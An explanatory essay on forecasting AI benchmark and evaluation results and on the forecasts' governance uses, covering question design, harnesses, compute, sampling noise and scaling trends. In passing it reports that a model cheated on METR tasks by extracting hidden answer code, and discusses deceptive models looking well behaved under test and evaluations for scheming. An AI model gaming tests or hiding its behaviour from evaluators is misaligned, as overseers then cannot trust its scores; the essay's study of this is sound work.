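# Forecasting AI evaluation results before the tests are run, and using the forecasts in governance

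## What is predicted, and why anyone would predict a test they could run

Developers and outside testers evaluate AI models before and after release, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model, what safeguards it needs and what a regulator should demand. Forecasting an evaluation result means predicting what a test will show before anyone runs it. Some machine-learning researchers do this to save the cost of testing. People who work on AI governance have other reasons. A developer that can predict how its model will behave probably understands it better than one that cannot, and a company or government that expects a dangerous capability next year can start preparing now.

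### Tests of ability and tests of tendency

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), some people use the term only for tests of the model and its outputs, while others include studies of its effects on users and society after release. Forecasters mostly need the narrow sense, because a test with a scoring method produces a number that can prove a prediction wrong.

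A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Cybench, for example, is a set of cybersecurity puzzles. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, noted in a 2025 call for proposals that the hardest ones take people days to solve. In a typical puzzle of this kind, the model must break into a deliberately insecure program and retrieve a hidden string of characters, and it solves the puzzle by submitting the right string. Cybench is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it tries.

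A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, gives the example of gender bias in rating job applications. A tester could make two copies of an application that differ only in the first name (Anna and Adam, say) and ask the model in separate conversations to rate each out of ten, without mentioning gender in the instructions. The score is the average gap over several hundred such pairs, and a model without the bias should score near zero.

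A model that retrieves the hidden string certainly has the ability to do so. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that such results also allow statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, though it is unclear how far they carry over to other settings. A failure proves much less, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out, for instance through a badly worded prompt, as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, and anyone who forecasts a capability score is also forecasting how hard the testers will try.

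In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) argued that a deceptive model could quite easily look well behaved under test, though it would struggle to hide an ability while its developers trained it directly on the relevant task. A forecaster might therefore predict such a model's propensity score exactly and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere.

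### What counts as a forecast

A forecast is a statement, made before anyone knows the result, of what the result will be or how likely the possible results are. An example is "there is a 70% chance that the model solves at least half the items". A statement like "the model will do well on Cybench" is too vague to be useful. Governance work relies heavily on threshold questions, which ask whether a score will reach a stated level by a stated date, such as "Will any model solve 80% of Cybench by 31 December?" Resolution means using rules fixed in advance to decide what the answer turned out to be.

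A forecast also needs a baseline to beat, meaning a simple prediction that takes no special insight, such as the past trend continued. If the best score on a benchmark has risen by five points a quarter for two years, anyone can predict another five points by extending the trend. That prediction may well be right, and for some purposes that is enough, but its success doesn't show whether the forecaster understands the models.

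### Three tasks under one name

"Predicting evaluation results" can mean any of three tasks, and a good record in one is weak evidence of skill in the others.

A forecaster can predict how an existing model will score on a test it has not taken, provided the test, or at least its design, is fixed. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied a hard version of this task in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers and described each test's task, data, scoring method and prompting method. They left out the dataset's name, the numerical results and any summary statistics, then asked other language models to predict the score from the description on a scale of 0 to 100.

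GPT-5, the best predictor tested, missed by about 15 points on average. Guessing the average score every time missed by 21 points on results from 2023–2024 and by 23 on those from 2025. This baseline has an advantage over a real forecaster because it uses the average of the scores being predicted. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students made a total of 140 guesses and missed by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for the baseline on the same items. The descriptions therefore do carry information, but an error of 15 points is far too large to tell whether a model falls just above or just below a safety threshold. GPT-5 was better at comparing two parts of the same test. It picked the one with the higher score well above half the time, which is enough to help a researcher choose which benchmark to build first.

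**Some forecasters predict the best score that any model will reach by a given date.** The model may not exist yet, so they have to guess who will train what, when it will be released, whether anyone will run the test and how much computing power will be spent on the answers. Because of these other factors, a forecaster who judged the progress of AI mathematics perfectly could still have missed the top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The leading models scored under 2% at its release, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 25% by early 2025. But Open Philanthropy cautioned that o3 used significantly more computing power while answering, that OpenAI ran the test itself, and that OpenAI had access to the benchmark.

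This is also a forecast of a maximum, and people's intuitions about maximums are poor. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of crossing a threshold by the end of the year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Developers copy one another's methods and tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the probability, but someone who judges each developer unlikely to succeed can still be badly wrong about whether any of them will.

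Some forecasts predict the result of a study with human participants. These studies matter because some risks depend on what people can do with a model's help. In a human uplift study, researchers typically give one group access to an AI model, withhold it from a comparable group, set both the same task and compare how they do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, includes such studies among its examples of evaluation methods. To forecast the result, someone has to predict how skilled the participants will be, how much they will use the model, whether they will notice its mistakes and how many will give up.

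Chance also plays a larger part, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would often miss the published result. Suppose a study has 50 people in each group, and the true success rate is 20% without the model and 30% with it. The standard error of the measured difference is √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50), or nearly 9 percentage points, which is almost as large as the effect. In about one such study in seven, the group with the model would do no better than the group without it.

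Forecasting tasks that share a subject are easy to confuse. Questions about AI and biology, for example, include whether a particular model will pass a biology quiz, whether any model will score 90% on it by December, and whether beginners with a model will succeed in a laboratory. A confident answer to the second question does very little to answer the third.

### Why not just run the test?

If the model exists and the test is cheap, running it is better than predicting its result. Chan raises a version of this objection to his own proposal, noting that a developer that doubts its safety tests could run a wider range of them instead of making predictions. Predictions are useful in cases where running the tests instead would not work.

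The most mundane reason is cost. Someone has to design a benchmark, label the data and pay for the computing power, and may then find that the test was too easy or too hard to tell models apart. Park and colleagues compare their method to virtual screening in drug research, where researchers use a rough computer score to choose which molecules are worth an expensive experiment. Open Philanthropy hoped that cheap safety evaluations could similarly show when to run expensive ones.

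No budget is large enough to test a model on every input, either. Reuel and colleagues calculate that the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Anyone who releases a model is therefore already predicting its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, whether or not they write the prediction down.

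Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Open Philanthropy described capability evaluations as closer to snapshots of current performance than guides to future development. A company planning its security for next year, or a legislature writing a law that takes effect in two years, has to rely on assumptions about future models.

A forecast can also give a developer time to prepare. Suppose a developer needs six months to secure its servers against the theft of a model, and runs the decisive test two weeks before the planned release. If the test finds the dangerous capability, the developer must either postpone the release by more than five months or release the model unprotected. A forecast half a year earlier that put the chance of this result at 40% would have given the developer reason to start the work, though the work might have proved unnecessary. Lead time is the period between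 a warning and the event, and even an accurate warning is of limited use if its lead time is shorter than the time needed to prepare safeguards.

The last reason applies even when the model is available and the test is easy to run. A correct prediction is evidence about the person who made it. Someone who correctly predicts which tasks a model will fail, without having run those tasks, seems to know something that a table of past results does not contain. The evidence is stronger when the prediction was harder, so the baseline matters a lot here.

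### The two governance arguments

One reason to predict test results is to check how well a developer understands its model. Users will put a released model into far more situations than its testers did, so the claim that it is safe rests on the developer's beliefs about how the test results carry over. Nobody can check those beliefs against real-world use before release, but a regulator can check them against a second set of tests that the developer has not run. Chan calls this a prediction evaluation, in which a person or organisation predicts a model's results on unseen tests and a judge grades the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator has a reason for caution. The strongest doubt comes from Hubinger, who saw no clear reason why skill at predicting behaviour that people can test would carry over to the case that matters most, a model that turns against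 its developers in circumstances nobody can stage beforehand.

The other argument for forecasts is that they give early warning. Many companies have made if-then commitments to take a set action, such as pausing training or tightening security, if a model reaches a stated capability. Open Philanthropy points out that people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can all accept such a commitment, since it takes effect only once the capability arrives. But that also means it may take effect late. A forecast lets companies start preparing before a test confirms the capability. The strongest objection is that the signs people watch for may not predict the danger. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that tests built in May 2024 for precursors to scheming (roughly, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) poorly predicted results on the more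 direct tests of that December.

These arguments call for different kinds of forecast. An early warning only has to be roughly right and arrive in time, no matter who produced it or how, so a line drawn through past scores will do. The same line is worthless as a check on understanding, because anyone could have drawn it. Hubinger pointed out that a developer could also train a second, similar model and observe its behavior, which might give excellent predictions but no additional understanding. Anyone commissioning a forecast should therefore decide which purpose it serves before choosing who makes it and what information they may use.

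### From forum posts to the EU Code

The idea of grading developers on their predictions developed on online AI safety forums in 2023. In March, Hubinger wrote a post responding to the wave of interest in behavioural tests that followed OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. He wanted standards that would examine whether developers understood their models, with stricter requirements for more capable ones. He listed "prediction-based evaluation" as one possible ingredient but doubted that it would be enough. Within months, a stricter proposal appeared on the forums that would require developers to predict a model's next-token probabilities on prompts from the government without running the model.

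Chan, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), credits Hubinger's post with an early discussion of the idea and develops it into something a regulator could try. In his version, the developer predicts success or failure on whole tasks, which is far less demanding than predicting token probabilities. He leaves open whether such predictions would be worthwhile, since people might be so uniformly bad at making them that a regulator would learn little from grading individual developers.

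The early-warning argument has had more influence on official practice. The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk from a model that require specified safeguards. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

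## Writing a forecast question that the test result can settle

To check a forecast later, people need to know what counts as the result. A benchmark score depends on many things besides the model, so the question writer has to specify in advance the benchmark's version, the software around the model, the computing power and attempts allowed, which models count, whose report will be used, the threshold, the deadline, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

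Many of the cases below come from a survey by AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, which asked people between November 2024 and January 2025 to predict how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the rules for each question and reports how the forecasts were holding up in May. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the final results with the organisers. Although the rules were unusually careful, the organisers still had to improvise.

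### Which version of the benchmark

Benchmarks can change while forecast questions about them are open. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath. The new version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Models rank in much the same order on both versions, but *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that scores on the new one are higher across the board.

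Six months earlier, someone writing questions about 2026 on Manifold, a prediction-market site, had defined the FrontierMath result as "the top score on this leaderboard". That score was then 40.7% for the main set and 18.8% for Tier 4, the hardest problems. The question writer didn't specify a benchmark version, and part of the later rise in scores came from the corrections rather than from better models.

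Naming a version carries a different risk, because testers may stop using it. The survey had a question on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. During 2025 its maintainers moved to a successor, OSWorld-Verified. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a market that copied the survey question, one trader looked for a way to convert scores between the two. There was no simple conversion, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had risen from 26–28% on the original to about 36% on the successor, while an OpenAI agent had fallen from 36% to about 31%. Eli Lifland, who decided the survey's resolutions, commented that he wanted to use the score on the original or his best estimate of it. By the end, traders were treating scores on the successor as valid.

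Epoch AI's review first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The market paid out by ten-point brackets, and the two figures fall in different brackets, one below 70% and one above. The human testers' score, 72.4%, also lies between them.

Binksmith and colleagues avoided this problem for Cybench by limiting the question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024, excluding any added later. Some measures change over time, and questions about them need a rule for handling the changes. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* concerns an index that combines many benchmarks. If Epoch AI changes the method, the latest official scores count, but if the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. This is probably the best possible rule for such an index, though forecasters must also predict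 what the resolver will decide.

### The harness, and what counts as a solution

A harness is the software, tools and limits within which a model takes a test. Changing the harness can affect a model's score more than moving to the next generation of models. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

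ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about the older setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

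A forecast question should use the adapter score if the aim is to learn what a model can do inside its developer's products. If the aim is to extend a trend in past scores, it should use the harness that produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

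A question also has to say what counts as solving a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) put its time horizon at 11.3 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. The answer to "Will the model's time horizon exceed 24 hours?" is therefore no if cheating counts as failure and yes under either of the other rules. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs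 from 13 to 11,400 hours.

### Compute and attempts

A model allowed to write ten times as much while working on a problem will sometimes solve more problems. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by giving recent models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. These budgets cover everything the model reads and writes during an attempt.

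| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so adding 12 points to every published score would be unwise. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models' scores were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a budget that looks generous today may miss more of a model's ability next year. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a function of compute.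 A question writer can similarly ask about the same threshold at two budgets.

Extra attempts also raise scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the smaller gain overstates the model's ability, because one correct submission anywhere in the run earned full credit.

The survey had this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, a model it had announced but not yet released. Binksmith and colleagues rejected the score because it took the best of five attempts, selected using hidden tests that working engineers cannot see. The best eligible score that month was 62%. Yet Epoch AI's review lists the ineligible 71.7% as the starting point for people who answered after o3's announcement, and some of them did extrapolate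 from about 72%.

On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, the same survey counted the best of 128 attempts as long as they cost less than paying a human expert. A rule like that can be reasonable, but forecasters need to see it before they answer. Epoch AI's official runs on problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős use a simpler rule of one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

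### Which models count, and who must report the score

Even a model's name may be too vague. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer version was the first model to complete both. The answer to "Will Mythos Preview complete both ranges?" would have been no for the earlier version and yes for the later one.

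Questions about the best score by any model need to specify whether unreleased models count, and whether a "model" includes third-party software built around it. The OSWorld rules allowed any AI system. One trader acknowledged misreading this as "model", and another had not noticed that the leaderboard's default view showed only one category of entries.

A score can differ by several points depending on who reports it. Respondents to the survey saw a starting score of about 25% on FrontierMath, from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the organisers resolved the question using Epoch AI's runs. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%. Later, technical problems kept Epoch AI from running GPT-5.2 Pro in its usual harness, so its staff entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 31%, up from the previous record of 19%.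 Under a rule that accepted only runs in the usual harness, the record would have stayed at 19%.

Accepting a report from anyone is worse. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with it, while the model's official score is 30.16%. But a narrow list of accepted reporters can miss good evidence, and so can a careless search. The survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. A question should therefore name the pages that the resolver will check. If it relies on an outside tester, the writer should also find out whether the developer can block publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to stop it from sharing conclusions that depended on confidential information.

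Someone also has to decide borderline cases, preferably a person with nothing to gain from the answer. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland explains that he stayed anonymous on the survey's leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving its questions and had chosen the scoring method.

### The threshold and sampling noise

Suppose a model can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 40 of them. The standard error of the model's score is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 percentage points. A threshold of 55% is 5 points above the model's true success rate, but the model will still reach it, by solving at least 22 tasks, about 32% of the time. If the threshold is "more than 55%", the model needs 23 tasks and the probability drops to 21%. Nobody can forecast the answer to either question with confidence, however well they understand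 the model. With 400 tasks, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the model would reach 55% less than 3% of the time.

This calculation treats the 40 tasks as a fresh sample from a larger pool. If the same model repeats the same 40 tasks, its score varies less, because it will solve some of them every time and others never. If it always solves 15, never solves 15 and has an even chance on each of the other 10, the standard error is about 4 points and the chance of reaching 55% is 17%. The set of solved problems can change between runs even when the score doesn't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in the web app and six in Epoch AI's usual harness. It solved eight different problems in all, so it solved only four both times.

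**Asking about the top score makes the noise worse.** If ten such models take the test and their luck is independent, at least one would reach 55% about 85% of the time, even though none has a true success rate above 50%. Averaging several runs of each model reduces this problem, but only a larger benchmark can reduce the uncertainty about how the models would do on other tasks.

A threshold must also lie within the range that the test can measure. The average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven RE-Bench tasks is 1.82, yet some respondents predicted a higher score. METR warned that 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably, so the test could not have reliably settled a question with a threshold of 200 hours.

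### The deadline, and a test that nobody runs

It is often better to ask about several dates, because a forecast that misses by a month may still be very useful to someone preparing safeguards. For example, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, made specific predictions for August of that year, and *Checking in on AI-2027* concludes that they came true in September. A grader using a deadline of 31 August would have marked them wrong.

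The question must also say what has to happen by the deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was still 18.8% on 21 December. Epoch AI's score of 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro came later. "By 21 December" could mean that the model exists, has been tested or has a public score by then. The last is the easiest to check, but it makes the forecast depend partly on how quickly testers work.

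Sometimes the full test is never run. The survey asked for the best average on all seven RE-Bench tasks, but the organisers used 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of them. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The two missing tasks could also have changed the result. Gemini's overall score would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on them, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5.

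A developer can also drop the measure that a question depends on. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas, including persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and the organisers left that question unresolved. OpenAI also changed how it tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they expected to declare the question on those risks ambiguous too, but the final review lists it as Yes.

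The two common rules for a missing result call for different probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the best model could pass a test and a 75% chance that anyone runs the test and publishes the score. If the two are independent, the right forecast is 60% (0.8 × 0.75) when a missing result counts as No, and 80% when it voids the question. In practice they are rarely independent, because developers have reasons to publish some scores and withhold others. Many survey respondents expected companies to withhold high scores on Cybench for fear of closer scrutiny. Where the answer matters for safety, whoever commissions the forecast should consider paying for the test as well.

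### A bad question and its repair

Here is a question that someone might easily write in October 2026:

> Will AI reach 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by June 2027?

The answer is already Yes in the Provider Adapter harness and still No in the Standard one. Strands Agents' claim might count or might not, and "by June" could mean the first day of the month or the last. A better version would be:

> Will ARC Prize publish a score of 80.0% or higher on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set, for any AI model in its Standard harness, by 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2027? The games and the harness must be the ones ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Only ARC Prize's own runs count. Each model gets one complete run at its highest reasoning setting, at a cost of no more than $50,000. Unreleased models count if ARC Prize names them. The resolver will check ARC Prize's leaderboard and announcements, and will accept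 corrections to the score until 31 July 2027. If no qualifying score of 80.0% or higher has appeared by the deadline, the answer is No, even if ARC Prize has stopped running the test. The companion question is whether ARC Prize will publish Standard-harness scores under these conditions for at least three new models between now and the same deadline.

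## Extrapolating from training compute and past scores

The easiest way to forecast an evaluation result is to extend the trend in past scores. A forecaster can do this in an afternoon with a list of published results. The estimate also serves as a baseline for more ambitious forecasts.

### Why the curve is S-shaped

A straight line fits percentage scores poorly because it eventually passes 100%. Real scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains this shape by assuming that a model's score rises roughly in line with its ability, but stays at 0% while the test is much too hard and at 100% once it is much too easy. Rounding off the corners where the line meets 0% and 100% gives an S-shaped curve. If the tasks are all about equally difficult, the curve is steep, and a small gain in ability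 takes models from solving almost none of them to solving almost all.

The usual formula is the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

Here t is the time since some starting date, a sets the score at that date, and b sets how fast the score rises. The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the score divided by one minus the score. A score of 20%, for example, has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor in every period of equal length.

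Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 20% in January and 40% in July. The odds of a correct answer have risen from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67 in six months. If they grow by the same factor in each of the next two six-month periods, they will reach 4.74 by the following July, a score of about 83%. Had the second score been 36%, the factor would have been 2.25 and the forecast about 74%. A four-point difference in the second score therefore changes the forecast by nearly nine points, and it moves the date when the forecast reaches 90% from 16 months after the second test to more than 20.

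A four-point difference in score is well within the sampling noise of a 40-task benchmark. A forecaster with only two scores therefore has very little evidence of a trend, and should fit the curve to as many comparable results as possible.

Forecasts made from the flat beginning of the curve are even less reliable. If the best model solves one of a benchmark's 50 problems in January and the best model in July solves two, the curve predicts a score of 15% for the following July. If the July model had solved one more problem, the prediction would be 38%. Ho and colleagues point out that most scores on the newest benchmarks are this low, and that their own fits probably overestimate those benchmarks' difficulty.

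The forecast can also be wrong if it assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%. A benchmark with faulty problems may have a maximum below 100%, and models can score about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test by guessing. The formula can account for both by scaling the S-curve to fit between a floor and a ceiling, but the forecaster has to know those two values. If a tenth of the problems in the first example were unsolvable, the forecast would be 78% instead of 83%.

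### Release date or training compute

A forecaster can plot scores against the date or against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared the two in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), building on two studies from 2024. David Owen found that compute predicted a model's overall result on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not its results on individual tasks. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single number per model explained around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, which suggested that a forecaster could first predict a model's general ability and then use that to predict its benchmark scores.

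Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods. Two are direct, and fit an S-curve to the benchmark scores against either release date or compute. The other four take two steps. They fit a straight line that predicts a measure of general ability from date or compute, and then an S-curve that converts ability into a benchmark score. For general ability they used one of two measures:

- Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
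- PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best separates strong models from weak ones.

The two-step methods can draw on more data than a direct fit, which uses only the few models that were the best of their time. The link between ability and score should be the same for weaker models, so the second step can use them all.

To test the methods on past data, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted only the errors on frontier models, those that beat every earlier model. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large errors.

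| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date was the best predictor of the top model's scores because it tracks everything that improves over time, including training methods that a count of operations doesn't include. In a separate test on all models, including weak ones, it was the worst predictor. Developers release small, cheap models every month, so a recent release date is only weak evidence that a model is capable.

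The ranking of the six methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because few frontier models were available to test on and some of the test periods lasted only two months. A difference of one or two points between methods could easily be due to chance, and the backtest is weak evidence of how accurate the methods are a year ahead.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Pimpale and colleagues then applied the second-best method, from release date through Elo, to three harder benchmarks that require models to act as agents, using tools over many steps. They chose this method because nearly every leading model has a public Elo rating. They made one forecast for a simple agent of their own design and one for the best published agents.

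| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | When a high score would arrive (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

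On SWE-bench Verified, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast. That miss was smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest, even though the forecast was made almost a year ahead. A forecast that repeated the previous winter's best score, 62%, would have missed by 19 points. The fitted curve rose from 87% to 90% in about two months, so at that pace the actual score was perhaps three months behind the forecast. This would have been a good forecast for a company deciding when to have safeguards ready.

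Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted most of the curve to models that did not spend extra computing power on reasoning before answering. Instead, the forecast was too high. Assuming a maximum score of 100% may have contributed, since a few faulty problems would keep scores below that, but one result is not enough to establish the cause.

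Their warning was right about RE-Bench. The forecast was 0.73, well below the 1.13 that the organisers of AI Digest's survey used for Gemini 3 Pro. Even if the model had scored zero on the two tasks missing from that average, it would have reached 0.81. Some of the gap comes from elicitation, because Pimpale and colleagues fitted the curve to eight models that METR had tested without much effort to get the best out of them, while the survey accepted the best of many attempts. The 95% interval for reaching expert level did include late 2025, but it spanned almost eight years, which is too wide to help anyone plan.

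### What a given amount of compute can achieve

Pimpale and colleagues asked how good the best model would be on a certain date. A regulator that uses training compute to decide which models need scrutiny would instead ask how high a model with a given amount of compute could score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to estimate this on six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. Most are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

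Zhang and colleagues measured only the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then adapt the model in post-training, for instance to follow instructions or reason through problems, so two models with the same pretraining can end up with very different scores. For each level of pretraining compute, the researchers therefore estimated the score that 98% of finished models do not exceed.

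Zhang and colleagues avoided using the highest score because it rises with the number of attempts and is sensitive to outliers. One small model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%. They did not investigate why, but they mention training on the test questions as a common cause of such unusually high scores.

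The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute, with an adjustable floor and ceiling. It is fitted by minimizing a penalty called the pinball loss. A model one point above the curve adds 49 times as much to the penalty as a model one point below it, so the total is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve.

The researchers sorted the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. Coverage error is the share of new models at or below the old curve, minus the intended 98%. It stayed within 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks: BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories).

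This result is weaker than it sounds. An error of −2 points means that 4% of the new models beat the curve, twice as many as intended. The error also can't exceed +2 points, because at that value no model beats the curve, so even a curve drawn far too high would get +2. The pinball loss is the better check because it also penalises a curve for being far above the scores. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curve's pinball loss was about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute, so using compute improves the forecasts moderately.

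Mathematics was an exception, with more new models than expected beating the old curve, especially in the earliest comparison. Post-training probably explains this. Models fresh from pretraining scored far below the curve on the mathematics problems, so better post-training methods had room to raise scores without more pretraining. On MMLU-Pro, these models already scored close to the curve, so post-training had little to add. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Some of both increases presumably came from training models of the same size on more text.

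The curves have held up reasonably well since. Zhang and colleagues tested 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026, and the old curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again in mathematics. But their comparisons between periods tested the curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. The coverage figures therefore don't show whether the curves would hold for a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it, which is the case a regulator would most like to know about.

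### Predicting a large model from small ones

A developer can train a series of small models with the same methods as the planned large one and extrapolate from their results, which outsiders usually can't do. A formula that relates performance to compute, data or model size is called a scaling law. Scaling laws work best for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Scores on the tests that people care about are harder to predict.

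OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous attempt. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It worked with the pass rate, meaning the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and found an approximate rule:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

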